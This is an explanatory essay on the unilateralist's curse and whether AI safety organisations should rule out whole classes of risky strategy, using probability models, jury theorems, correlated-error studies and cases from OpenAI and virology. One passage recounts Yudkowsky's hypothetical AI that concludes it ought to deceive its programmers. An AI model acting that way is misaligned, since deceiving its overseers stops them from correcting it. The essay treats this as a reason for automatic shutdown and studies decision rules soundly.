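# The unilateralist's curse as an argument for ruling out risky AI safety strategies

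## What the curse is, and what it is asked to justify

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take harmful steps too often when each member can act alone and follows their own estimate of what is best. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) is the standard account, with examples from virology, geoengineering and journalism. People who work on reducing the dangers of advanced AI have since applied the argument to their own plans. Some of them go well beyond the paper's conclusions and hold that the field should rule out whole classes of risky plans in advance, without weighing each proposal on its merits.

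The Oxford philosopher Bradford Saad gives a worked example in *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*. Ten organisations all want to prevent the mistreatment of AI systems that may deserve moral consideration for their own sake. Any one of them could turn the subject into a fight in national politics. In hard cases like this one, each organisation judges correctly nine times in ten whether doing so would help. Suppose it would do harm. The chance that all ten see this is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%.

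A single organisation with the same record would take the harmful step 10% of the time. With five organisations, the chance that at least one takes it is 41%, and with twenty it is 88%. Each organisation's judgement is as good as before, but a larger group has more chances for somebody to be wrong, and nine correct refusals don't stop the tenth organisation from acting. A group of ten will usually take a harmful step, but it will miss a beneficial one only if all ten misjudge it, which happens one time in ten billion.

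The 65% is the chance that somebody takes the step if it is harmful. The chance that a step is harmful, given that somebody has taken it, also depends on what share of proposed steps are harmful to begin with.

### The conditions

A unilateralist situation is one in which any single member of a group can carry out, or block, an initiative whatever the others think. (Blocking is the mirror image of acting, and the same reasoning applies to it with the sign reversed.) Not every such situation carries the curse. It arises when these conditions hold, at least roughly:

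- The members share a goal and disagree only about whether the step would serve it.
- Any one of them can take the step, and one is enough.
- Their estimates are fallible, and each makes independent errors, meaning that one member's mistake tells you nothing about the mistakes of the others.
- The step has the same value whoever takes it.
- Each member follows the naive rule: act whenever your own estimate of the value is above zero.

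Real cases will meet these conditions only in part, and it matters which ones fail. Independence fails, for example, if all ten organisations rely on the same flawed forecast and so make the same error. When errors are wholly shared, ten judgements are no better than one, and the chance of the harmful step drops from 65% back to 10%. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because an organisation that makes a shared error will find that everyone it consults agrees with it.

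The power to act alone is a matter of degree too. Saad describes a variant in which nobody can start an AI rights movement alone but any two advocates can. With ten advocates of the same reliability, the chance that at least two misjudge a harmful step is about 26%. If three are needed, the chance is about 7%. Requiring more advocates lowers the risk considerably, but a group in which nobody can act alone can still face a milder version of the curse.

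Saad thinks the assumption that the step has the same value whoever takes it is usually false. Organisations differ in reliability, and the least reliable will act wrongly most often and are also likely to do the worst job of whatever they start. The assumption simplifies the mathematics but probably understates the damage.

The list does not include selfishness. Everyone in the model wants the common good, though *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), the working paper that preceded the published article, leaves open what the common good is. Self-interest can also lead people to do harm, but that is a different problem with different remedies.

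The model also assumes no bias. Each person's estimate equals the true value plus a random error that is as likely to be negative as positive. The average of the estimates would be close to the truth, but the step goes ahead if the highest one is above zero, and the highest of several unbiased estimates tends to be too high. Optimism bias would make matters worse, because even one person acting alone would then go wrong too often, but Bostrom and colleagues treat that as unrelated to the curse. Pessimism bias might offset the curse in a group of moderate size. However, as long as large errors remain possible, adding people still raises the chance that somebody goes ahead.

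The curse applies to reversible steps as well as irreversible ones. Irreversibility makes it worse, as Bostrom and colleagues say, but a group that can undo its mistakes still spends effort undoing them, and the damage may come before anyone notices. Their clearest historical example is an irreversible one. In 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia for hunting, and their descendants stripped large areas of farmland. Many other people could have done the same. Without knowing how many of them considered it and decided against it, we can't easily tell whether Austin was the optimistic outlier the model describes or simply gave the decision little thought.

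### The winner's curse

The argument derives from an older one in auction theory, where the evidence is better. *Winner's Curse*, a short encyclopedia entry by Kagel and Levin, traces the idea to three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, who claimed in 1971 that oil companies were earning unexpectedly low returns on drilling leases they had won at auction. A tract holds the same amount of oil whoever drills it, but each company's experts have to estimate that amount, and some guess too high and others too low. Even if the estimates are right on average, the winner will tend to be a company whose experts guessed high, so it will tend to pay too much. The more bidders there are, the higher the top estimate and the larger the mistake.

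Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, describes a simple experiment by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson that shows the effect. In 48 auctions across twelve classes, they sold business students jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8. The students' average estimate of a jar's value was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so the average winner lost about two dollars. This result is useful for the present argument because the winners overpaid even though the students tended to guess too low.

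The number of bidders matters in experiments as well as in theory. Thaler also reports experiments in which Kagel and Levin gave each bidder a noisy private signal of an object's value. Groups of three to five earned about 65% of what fully rational bidders would have earned. Groups of six or seven lost an average of 88 cents per auction, while rational bidders would have gained $4.68. The bidders became more aggressive as the number of rivals grew, although rational bidders would have become more careful.

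Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. One study of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico found that the companies lost money on average. Another analysis of the same sales, using different assumptions about prices and interest, found that they made a profit, although 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have done better by bidding less. Kagel and Levin concede that field data seldom settle the question, which is why economists turned to experiments.

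A bidder in an auction wants a bargain for itself, whereas the members of the group in the unilateralist's curse all want the same outcome for everyone. The unilateralist is also in a worse position. An oil company that overbids pays for its own mistake and has every reason to study it, but when an organisation wrongly takes a step on behalf of a common cause, most of the harm falls on other people, and the organisation may never find out.

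### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues call their remedy the principle of conformity. Under this principle, people "acting out of concern for the common good in a unilateralist situation" should reduce their likelihood of unilaterally undertaking or spoiling the initiative "to a level that *ex ante* would ...". *Ex ante* means as judged before anyone knows how the case will turn out. By their definition, a policy lifts the curse if universal adherence to it could be expected to remove the excess of initiatives that the curse produces (or the shortage, where the problem is people blocking initiatives).

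So under the principle, people should be less likely to act alone, but they need not rule it out. The wording doesn't strictly exclude a likelihood of zero, which would also remove the excess, but every method that Bostrom and colleagues propose for complying with the principle leaves room for action. People can pool their information and reasoning, adjust their own estimates to allow for the curse, or keep their own opinion and let the group or an institution decide, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought".

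Their oddest illustration is a rule that only the group's tallest member may act, and should do so whenever the step looks good to them. It isn't a serious proposal, but it lifts the curse because the decision no longer belongs to whoever is most optimistic. If one of the ten organisations is picked arbitrarily to decide, the chance of taking a harmful step falls from 65% to 10%, and the chance of missing a beneficial one rises from almost nothing to 10%. If all ten agreed never to take the step, those figures would be 0% and 100%. The arbitrary rule complies with the principle while letting somebody act on a purely personal judgement, which a ban would forbid.

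### Risky safety strategies and four ways to respond

A risky safety strategy is a step meant to reduce danger from AI that might increase it. Three examples:

- publishing safety research that could also help people build dangerous systems;
- making AI risk a partisan issue early, which might bring quick action and might also set one party against all later action;
- racing to build advanced AI first in order to make it safe, which may speed up everyone else.

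The curse comes to mind because many organisations and individuals work on AI safety, they want broadly the same thing, and few of them need anyone's permission to act. Their estimates of how much a step would help are also very uncertain, and often they are unsure whether it would help at all. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* collects remarks by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He thinks that most work touching on policy has a high chance of doing harm, and that most work in AI affects policy, including technical research on how to make AI systems behave as intended. If he is right, nearly everything the field does might increase the danger, so anyone who wants to rule out risky strategies as a class will have to say which strategies count as risky.

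Blanket abstention is a norm that nobody takes any step of a given class, however good a particular case looks. Under the alternative, case-by-case judgement, people decide on each proposal by its own estimated value. A ban is attractive because, if people follow it, even the most optimistic person won't act, whatever they think of the particular case. But it also rules out every good step in the class. Whether the ban is worth that loss depends on how many good steps there are and how much they would achieve, and we can't infer either from the fact that the curse exists.

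People who favour discounting would leave the decision with the individual, who would act only when their estimate clears a threshold high enough to allow for the curse. They reason that your choice affects the outcome only if no other organisation takes the step. In that case, under the naive rule, the other nine have all judged the step harmful, and you should count that as evidence before acting. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, an essay that applies the game theory of jury voting to the problem, stresses that the standard result holds only for people who skip this reasoning and act on their first impression. On that view, the curse is a mistake that a careful person can correct alone, without a ban or a meeting, though the essay also finds that a group does far better if it votes.

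One response to the curse is for the members to decide as a group, by consulting each other, voting or handing the question to a body they all accept. In Saad's example, the tenth organisation could have asked the other nine and learned that they all expected harm, and why. This can be difficult in practice because people in a unilateralist situation do not always know who else is in it. When the step is releasing dangerous information, explaining it to the others may already release part of it. Consultation will not always end in agreement either, so the group also needs a way of deciding that the losing side will respect.

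The last position is that people should be free to act on their own judgement. Hornbein defends it in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* (2020), arguing that many forces already hold people back from acting alone: conformity, loyalty to friends, the punishment of dissenters, and the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything. A general rule of deference would add another. Hornbein thinks people who oppose an action should argue from the specific harm they expect it to do. Hornbein grants that some fields, such as the sharing of weapons technology, warrant particular caution, but argues that the dangers there are already widely understood and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor part of the problem.

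## When never acting beats acting on one's own judgement

Bostrom and colleagues use their model to compare six ways of deciding whether to take a risky step. None of the six is a ban, but the model can also be used to assess one. Every comparison with a ban below is this reference's own calculation, first on their assumptions and then in a simpler example.

### The model

Let V be the true value of a step, positive if it would help and negative if it would do harm. Each of N people can take the step, and each estimates its value as V plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution. F(x) is the probability that an error is x or less.

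Under the naive rule, a person holds back when their estimate is zero or below. This happens when their error is −V or less, which has probability F(−V). Because the errors are independent, the probability that all N people hold back is F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. So the probability that somebody acts is:

1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose that V = −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. F(1) is 0.841, so a single person would take the harmful step 16% of the time. The chance that somebody takes it is 49.9% with four people (Bostrom and colleagues say it passes 50% at four), 58% with five, and 82% with ten. It climbs towards 100% as more people join. If V = +1 instead, all five people in a group of five will hold back in only about one case in 10,000.

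The expected payoff is V times the chance that somebody acts. For five people at V = −1 it is −0.58, which is about the worst they can do at any value of V. If the step is twice as harmful, the chance that somebody takes it drops to 11% and the expected loss to 0.22. If it is three times as harmful, the expected loss is only 0.02. Most of the damage in this model comes from moderately bad steps that are hard to judge, because people seldom mistake a disaster for a good idea. That result follows from the thin tails of the normal distribution, and real people may make large errors more often.

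### What abstention has to beat

Never acting has a value of zero whatever V is, so it does better than the naive rule on every harmful step and worse on every good one. Which rule is better overall depends on the mix of steps that people propose. In their worked example, Bostrom and colleagues draw V from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1, so good and bad steps are equally common and, on average, equally large.

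Each harmful step can be paired with a good one of the same size. At V = 1 and V = −1, at least one of five people takes the good step 99.99% of the time and the bad one 58% of the time, for an average gain of 0.21 per step. Every other pair also has a positive average gain, because the better a step is, the more likely somebody is to take it. The average gain over the whole distribution is also 0.21, compared with zero for never acting, 0.35 for a majority vote among the five, and 0.40 if they knew the true value.

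The same point holds more generally. Write a(V) for the probability that somebody acts, and E for an average over all the steps in the class. The expected payoff of the naive rule is then:

E[V · a(V)] = E[V] · E[a(V)] + Cov(V, a(V))

The last term, the covariance, measures whether action is more common when V is high. It can't be negative, because a(V) never falls as V rises. So if the steps in a class are worth zero or more on average, the naive rule has an expected payoff of zero or more. This holds even if the errors aren't normal, independent or unbiased. It could fail only if people were more likely to approve worse steps than better ones.

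The advantage shrinks as more people are added. In the worked case, one person gains 0.28 per proposal, five gain 0.21 and ten gain 0.14. The gain approaches zero because a very large group takes nearly every step, good or bad, and the average step is worth nothing. But it never drops below zero, so the ban isn't better at any group size.

The curse alone doesn't show that abstention is better even than the naive rule. An advocate of abstention also needs the premise that most steps in the class are bad, or that the harm from the bad ones outweighs the gain from the good ones. With five people in the normal model, the average value of a step has to fall to about −0.36 before abstention does better than the naive rule, and at that point about 36% of steps are still good. Karnofsky's view that most work touching on policy has a high chance of doing harm would not be enough, because a class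 of steps that usually fail can still have a positive average value if the successes are large.

### Eleven judges

Those who favour a ban usually have in mind cases where the possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit, and a simpler example shows the effect of this imbalance. Eleven people consider a series of proposals. Each correctly judges whether a proposal is good nine times in ten, and their errors are independent. Carrying out a good proposal gains 1, and carrying out a bad one loses L. Let g be the share of proposals that are good.

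Under the naive rule, the group takes almost every good step and takes a bad one with probability 1 − 0.9¹¹, or 69%. The average payoff per proposal is therefore g − 0.69(1 − g)L, and abstention is better whenever this is negative. If L = 1, abstention is better when fewer than 41% of proposals are good. If L = 10, so that one bad step cancels the gains from ten good ones, abstention is better when fewer than 87% are good.

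This case for a ban looks strong because the naive rule is easy to beat. Suppose instead that one of the eleven, picked arbitrarily, decides for everyone. Abstention then does better only if fewer than 10% of proposals are good when L = 1, or fewer than 53% when L = 10. If the eleven take a majority vote, the group makes a mistake only when at least six of them are wrong about the same proposal, which has a 0.03% chance of happening. Even with L = 10, abstention beats the vote only if fewer than about 0.3% of proposals (roughly one in 340) are good.

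A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 explains why the vote does so well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement. If a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and each member independently has the same probability, above one half, of being right, then the chance that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

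Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the obverse of this theorem, because the highest estimate decides the outcome rather than the average. With the same eleven people making the same errors, a harmful step goes ahead 69% of the time if one approval is enough and 0.03% of the time if six are required.

If independent error were the only problem, a ban would have almost no advantage over a vote. The group would already have enough information to tell good proposals from bad, and a ban would leave that information unused.

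### When the judges are wrong together

Suppose there is also a 5% chance, on any proposal, that all eleven judges are wrong together, perhaps because they rely on the same mistaken forecast, and that their errors are otherwise independent as before. With L = 10, abstention then beats a majority vote if fewer than about 35% of proposals are good, compared with 0.3% when all errors were independent.

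| Who decides | L = 1 | L = 10 | L = 10, with a 5% chance that all err together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who approves (naive rule) | 41% | 87% | 88% |
| One judge, picked arbitrarily | 10% | 53% | 63% |
| Majority of the eleven | 0.03% | 0.3% | 35% |

*Abstention does better when the share of good proposals is below the figure shown.*

The added errors lower each person's reliability from 90% to 85.5%, which could explain part of the rise. But eleven independent judges with 85.5% reliability would have a break-even point of only about 2%, so the rest of the rise comes from the errors being shared. Recruiting more judges would hardly help, because the majority of an infinitely large group would still be wrong 5% of the time.

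Dietrich and List (2002) proved a general version of this in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*. In their example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene. Every juror sees the same hair, and adding jurors doesn't make it less misleading. The jurors in their model differ only in how they interpret the same evidence, and each is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 100%.

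A stricter voting rule may not help. Suppose that the eleven judges rely on common evidence that is misleading 5% of the time, and that each of them reads it correctly nine times in ten. The break-even point is again about 35%, and no voting rule based on the same opinions can lower it by more than a fraction of a percentage point. The evidence points the right way 19 times for every time it misleads, so even a unanimous vote in favour can't be more than 19 times as likely for a good proposal as for a bad one. If a mistake does ten times as much harm as a success does good, and good proposals are rare enough, such a vote doesn't justify acting. Abstention is then the best policy for a group that can't get new evidence.

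People can make the same errors without influencing each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that votes are statistically independent just because no voter influenced another. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but they may still have read the same reports, learned the same methods and adopted the same concepts. Organisations that work on AI safety plainly share many of these sources, methods and concepts.

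*Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on how groups of fallible judges reach reliable answers, distinguishes between two kinds of shared influence. Some only add noise, so a majority still converges on the truth, but more slowly. Others can make the typical judge more likely to be wrong than right, which leaves a rate of error that no number of judges can remove. Even a mild correlation between judges greatly reduces the benefit of having more of them. At a correlation of 0.1, the vote shares of a thousand judges are about as noisy as those of ten independent ones.

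Some direct evidence on how large shared errors can be comes from AI models. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 language models approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematical problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. They collected 174,384 votes on items whose correct answers they knew. Among the models with openly available weights, the errors of models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6, on a scale where 1 means that two models fail on the same cases. If each judge is right 80% of the time, correlations in the range they measured would leave a majority vote with between 21% and 90% of a single judge's errors, however many judges were added. These figures don't transfer to human organisations, but they show that nominally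 separate judges can be far less diverse than they look.

A case from virology suggests that people have the same problem. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) discusses gain-of-function research on influenza, in which scientists give a virus new abilities to study it. When critics challenged the work, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviews by colleagues whose priorities were close to their own. A vote among those reviewers would have removed the occasional eccentric opinion but not an assumption they all shared.

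Shared errors also weaken the curse. Li and Hai prove that when one approval is enough to go ahead, a group accepts fewer proposals the more strongly its members' errors are correlated, so it avoids some bad proposals but also misses some good ones. They also show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a less complete consensus if judges' errors are more closely correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

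### How lopsided the harm is

The 35% figure depends on lopsided harm as well as on shared error. If L = 1, the same 5% chance of a common mistake puts the break-even point at 5%, meaning that abstention beats a majority vote unless at least 5% of proposals are good. If L = 100 and the errors are all independent, the break-even point is 3%. With L = 100 and a 5% chance of common error, it rises to 84%. Shared error and lopsided harm multiply each other's effect, while the number of people able to act alone barely affects the result. A single organisation with sole control over a dangerous step, relying on the same misleading evidence, would have much the same reason not to take it. The case for a blanket ban over a vote therefore rests mainly on these two premises rather than on the curse.

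Armstrong thinks the curse deserves most attention where there is a small chance of extreme harm, where regulation is weak and where the technology is new, and that future AI fits all three categories. The reasoning is that most institutions already have ways to catch mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it to the next stage of development, even though many rival researchers are screening drugs too, because later stages exist largely to find such dangers, which keeps L small. If no later stage would catch a mistake, the person proposing the step has to allow for the full harm.

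A ban on all "risky" steps would lump together cases with very different values of L. If others can review, limit or reverse a step, its possible harm may be no greater than its possible benefit, while the possible harm of a similar step without such protection might be a hundred times its possible benefit. The break-even points are so sensitive to L that anyone arguing for a ban has to say roughly what L is for the class of steps in question, and how many proposals in that class are good.

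### Why the best bar never loses to a ban

For people who discount their own judgement, a bar of zero gives the naive rule, and a bar that no estimate could reach gives abstention. Since abstention is one of the available settings, the best setting can't do worse than a ban. The same is true of voting. Requiring twelve approvals from eleven judges amounts to a ban, so a group that picks the best threshold from a range that includes twelve can't do worse than a ban either.

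In Bostrom and colleagues' worked example, the group's expected payoff is highest when each person acts only on estimates above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four. These thresholds require considerable caution but are far from a rule of never acting. Never acting is not the best rule even when the average step is harmful. Suppose the average step has a value of −1, so that only 16% of steps are good. Five people who follow the naive rule lose 0.22 per proposal, but they gain 0.04 if they act only on estimates above about 1.6. In the normal model, a high enough estimate always justifies action, because estimates have no upper limit and a very high one is strong evidence that the step is good.

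With simple yes-or-no judgements, the best setting can be "never". *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* explains why in a footnote, for a model in which half of all proposals are good. If everybody else has resolved never to act, you can't infer from their inaction what they think of the proposal. You have only your own judgement, and you should act on it if your reliability exceeds the confidence the decision requires. With L = 10, you need to be about 91% sure that a step is good, but if you are right nine times in ten, your favourable judgement makes you only 90% sure. So if the eleven judges can't communicate, none of them should ever take a step of this kind.

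But the conclusion applies only to acting alone. If the same eleven people vote on the same proposals and their errors are independent, they gain about 0.50 per proposal, nearly the maximum possible. The principle of conformity supports a rule against acting without the others, which would be right here. It doesn't support a rule against the step itself, which would be a serious mistake because the group would lose that gain.

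So the case for blanket abstention has to rest on people's inability to follow better rules. Bostrom and colleagues also have doubts about whether people can follow them. To find the best bar, people need to know how many others could act, how large their errors tend to be and how good the proposals in the class usually are. Values in real decisions also seldom come as numbers that people can compare. Li and Hai did choose better voting thresholds for their language models, cutting the average loss by about 16% compared with simple majority voting. Roughly four fifths of that improvement came from allowing for how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other, and the rest from allowing for correlated errors. But they could measure the models' reliability on hundreds of items with known answers, and people deciding whether to take a novel step in AI safety have no such record.

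A ban also depends on estimates, since somebody has to judge that the class is bad enough. But that judgement can be rougher, and people need to make it only once. When the class really is bad, a ban also gives up little. In the example where steps average −1, the ideal bar gains only 0.04 more per proposal than a ban, while lapsing into the naive rule loses 0.22. A group that would lapse in more than about one case in six would do better with the ban, provided people kept to it.

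Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, offer evidence on whether people would lapse. In eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, people often acted when a step looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. They also tried to avoid sole responsibility for a bad outcome, which sometimes stopped them from taking steps that looked good. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted alone too often. Fear of responsibility reduced this excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. The argument for a ban based on human weakness is therefore strongest where many people can act. It is weaker for a handful of organisations that know they are handling something dangerous, although a high L would otherwise make a ban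 most attractive there.

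## The case for ruling out whole classes of strategy

The case for ruling out whole classes of strategy starts from situations in which people can neither reliably set a sensible bar for acting nor hold a vote and respect the result. A group that could do either would have little need for a ban.

Hardly anyone in AI safety argues outright that the curse calls for blanket abstention. *Unilateralist's curse*, the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the topic, suggests group decisions, deliberation with others or a norm of deferring. In *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, Saad recommends consultation and more cautious standards rather than abstention.

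Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rules out one whole class of strategy, unlawful violence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he tells people who fear AI not to use it, however desperate they are. He argues that it wouldn't work, because stopping one company or researcher would leave all the others at work, and factions that turn violent lose public sympathy. His argument doesn't rely on the curse. If no step in a class does any good, a ban gives up nothing useful, and people can agree to it without any theory of group decisions. A ban is harder to justify when some steps in the class would help. Anyone who wants to ban such a class has to rely on arguments from writers who stopped short of a ban themselves.

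### Not knowing who else could act

To set the right bar, you need a rough idea of how many other people could take the step. But people who considered it and decided against it usually leave no trace. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction, and guessed correctly that other scientists were doing similar experiments. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he at first decided to tell nobody. Others plausibly did the same, in which case none of them could tell how many others were keeping silent.

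How much it matters if people miscount who else could act depends on the average value of the class of steps. Suppose that errors are normally distributed, steps in the class have an average value of −1, and twenty people could act. By this reference's own calculation, the best bar for acting is then about 2.1, and the group gains 0.05 per proposal. If each of the twenty believes that only one other person could act, they will set the bar at about 1.25 and lose 0.03 per proposal, so they would do better with a ban. If the average step is worth zero, the same mistake still leaves them with a gain of 0.18, about half of what the right bar would give. So, at least in this model, not knowing how many people could act supports a ban only when the average step is harmful.

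### Secrecy

Even people who know who else could act may be unable to consult them without revealing the information they are unsure about publishing. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that such people could imagine a vote, and act only if they think a majority of those able to act would be in favour. This requires no communication, but people may overestimate how far others share their views. Bostrom and colleagues think the rule would still help somewhat, provided that enthusiasts realise they are keener than most.

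Secrecy strengthens the case for a ban because it rules out voting, the strongest alternative. In the earlier example with lopsided harm, the eleven judges did very well by voting, but if they had been unable to communicate, none should ever have acted.

However, people can discuss a class openly without describing anything in it. They can debate whether anyone should publish methods for making viruses more dangerous without revealing one. William Saunders, who worked for three years at OpenAI on controlling advanced AI, similarly suggests in *Principles for the AGI Race* that decision-makers who worry about leaks can ask for views on hypothetical situations before they arise. He also thinks that fear of informing an enemy should rest on evidence of a specific threat, since otherwise people can use it to avoid consulting anyone. But a group that can debate hypothetical cases in advance could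 also agree on something less drastic than a ban, such as a trusted reviewer people can safely show their plans to.

### Who finds the exception

Anyone who accepts a ban will eventually meet a case where breaking it looks clearly better. Saunders describes a conversation about such a case at OpenAI, when the company was drafting its Preparedness Framework, a scheme for measuring and responding to the dangers of its models. The most severe risk level, "Critical", covered systems that could endanger humanity. The first draft didn't say whether OpenAI would release a system it knew to be Critical. When the staff discussed this, a senior executive asked, in effect, whether Saunders couldn't imagine a situation where releasing one would be right.

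Almost anyone can imagine a case that would justify breaking a ban. The danger is that somebody will wrongly believe they are in one, and when many people judge separately, that person will tend to be whoever is most optimistic about the step. Suppose the eleven judges adopt a ban but allow each other to break it in exceptional cases. Each still wrongly approves of a harmful step 10% of the time, and in half of those cases also decides that the case is exceptional. The chance that somebody takes the harmful step is then 43%, compared with 69% without a ban. To get it below 5%, each judge would have to wrongly claim an exception in fewer than about one harmful case in 200.

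The person who claims that a plan deserves an exception is often the one who thought of it. Saad notes that people favour their own ideas, partly because the blind spots that let them come up with an idea can also keep them from seeing its flaws. A stricter standard may not correct this bias, because the same person judges whether the plan meets it.

Yudkowsky's essay *Ethical Injunctions* illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose programmers haven't finished building its goals. If the AI concludes that it ought to deceive them, the most likely explanation is a fault in its goals. Yudkowsky would want it to shut down automatically, because a faulty system that reconsidered the rule would probably find a reason not to shut down. The human equivalent is "a rule that guards you from your own cleverness". Yudkowsky doubts that people can instead allow for their known biases and calculate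 again, asking "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?"

A related worry appears in *galaxy brain resistance*, a summary of an essay by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Some styles of argument can justify anything, and people tend to use them to defend conclusions they had already chosen for other reasons. Buterin recommends holding firm principles that override clever reasoning and avoiding incentives that would distort one's thinking.

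*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a case in which many people claim the same exception. Leaders of AI companies argue that they must race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things a human can) because their rivals are less competent or less careful. Each leader may sincerely believe that only their own company can be trusted to manage the technology safely, but when several act on that belief, the race speeds up and the danger grows for everyone. A norm that only the most responsible company should race would change little, because every company could believe it qualified.

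Yudkowsky leaves open the possibility of exceptions and declines to endorse rules that bind people whatever they know. One of the essay's examples is the Norwegian saboteurs who sank a ferry during the Second World War to destroy heavy water meant for Germany's nuclear programme. They didn't warn the watchman who had helped them, and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built the bomb even without the sabotage, but can't bring himself to condemn the decision. If real exceptions exist, the argument supports taking the decision away from the person who wants to act, which either a total ban or a reviewer with no stake in the plan would do.

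### Harms that cannot be undone

*Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes "fragile fields", where one person's mistake can set back everyone else and the possible harm can equal or exceed the possible good. It contrasts these with novel-writing, where someone who can't find a publisher has at worst wasted some time. Saunders fears the harm from acting more than the harm from not acting when a failure would be unrecoverable. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, until calculations ruled it out. Saunders thinks even a one-in-a-thousand chance of this would probably have been too high.

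Irreversibility also makes the curse worse over time. A group that decides against an irreversible step can reconsider it every year, but it can't undo the step if it wrongly decides in favour even once. Suppose the group has a 2% chance each year of wrongly deciding to take a harmful step, independent of its decisions in other years. Over twenty years, the chance that it takes the step is 33%. A group that rules the step out permanently avoids this risk, though it also gives up the chance to learn that it was wrong to do so.

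*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* paraphrases a guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast who thinks that the odds of ambitious AI work doing good are worse than 51 to 49, and that people always tend to overestimate how robustly good their actions are. At exactly 51 to 49, a step is worth taking only if a failure does at most 4% more harm than a success does good. If failures are also harder to reverse than successes, very few steps would meet that condition.

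However, inaction can be irreversible too. People propose risky safety strategies because they fear a disaster, and if the disaster is likely without those strategies, refusing any risk may be as final as taking the wrong one. Irreversibility favours abstention when waiting keeps the other choices open. How often waiting does that in AI depends on how close the danger is and what else might prevent it, and people in the field disagree about both.

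### A rule that outsiders can check

Rule consequentialists hold that an act is right if it follows the set of rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Saunders favours this approach for decisions about advanced AI because good rules still work when your picture of the world is wrong or somebody has deliberately misled you. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that the best set of rules includes a norm against unilateral action, since most people can't do the calculations that discounting requires. But they have in mind rules for deferring to a group or an institution, so a defender of abstention has to argue that a ban would work better than deference.

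The best argument for banning a whole class of strategy is probably that outsiders can see whether organisations comply. Suppose organisations agree to act only when they estimate a strategy's value at above 1. When one of them acts, the others can't tell whether it honestly estimated 1.2 or estimated 0.3 and went ahead anyway. Under a ban, acting at all breaks the agreement, whatever the estimate. Organisations that can check on each other have less reason to fear that rivals will exploit their restraint. A ban is also simple enough to explain to a newcomer in one sentence.

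A rule against acting without a committee's approval is nearly as short and easy to check as a ban, and it still lets people take good steps. The need for a simple rule therefore supports a ban mainly where there is no committee that people trust and can safely inform. Even there, the ban might be temporary. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could settle the safety questions together.

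### Where institutions already contain the curse

Armstrong accepts the mathematics of the curse but thinks most fields already keep it under control. Most cities could probably afford to release sulphates to cool the planet, yet Armstrong finds it very unlikely that one city would do so over the objections of the rest of the world. Governments usually settle such questions through long negotiations, in which they share information and eventually overrule the few weaker parties who still object. In business, society benefits from letting entrepreneurs try new ideas, even if most people correctly think a particular idea is worthless.

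Such protections are weakest in fields like future AI, where the risks are extreme, regulation is thin and the technology is new. Armstrong gives leaded petrol as an example of thin regulation. Governments in the 1920s were poorly equipped to detect and control pollution, so nobody was likely to catch the designer's mistake, and the designer should have taken much more care. Even in these areas, Armstrong advises only extra caution. He says a large technology company should not rely on its first impression of an innovation, but that this "doesn't mean they shouldn't do it".

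Since Armstrong wrote in 2016, governments and companies have adopted rules for advanced AI, including new laws and commitments in 2025 and 2026. These rules weaken the case for abstention to the extent that someone other than the proposer can stop a risky step in time. A duty to publish a safety plan or report an accident may make a company more careful, but the company still decides whether to go ahead. A voluntary commitment has the same weakness if the company judges its own compliance. After Saunders and others objected to the draft Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised not to release models rated High or Critical unless it could reduce the risk. But the chief executive still decided whether a model was safe enough, and could overrule the company's safety advisers.

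Even when national laws give somebody the power to stop a step, the problem can remain between countries. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone defers to their own government, the country with the most favourable view of a step is the most likely to allow it. In April 2026 Yudkowsky raised a similar objection to a proposed national ban on new data centres, arguing that a dangerous AI could come from a data centre anywhere. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* calls instead for a treaty that would put the chips used for large AI systems under international supervision. Laws about building AI also don't govern many of the steps that safety advocates might take, such as turning AI into a partisan issue, so Armstrong's point about thin regulation still applies to much of what they do.

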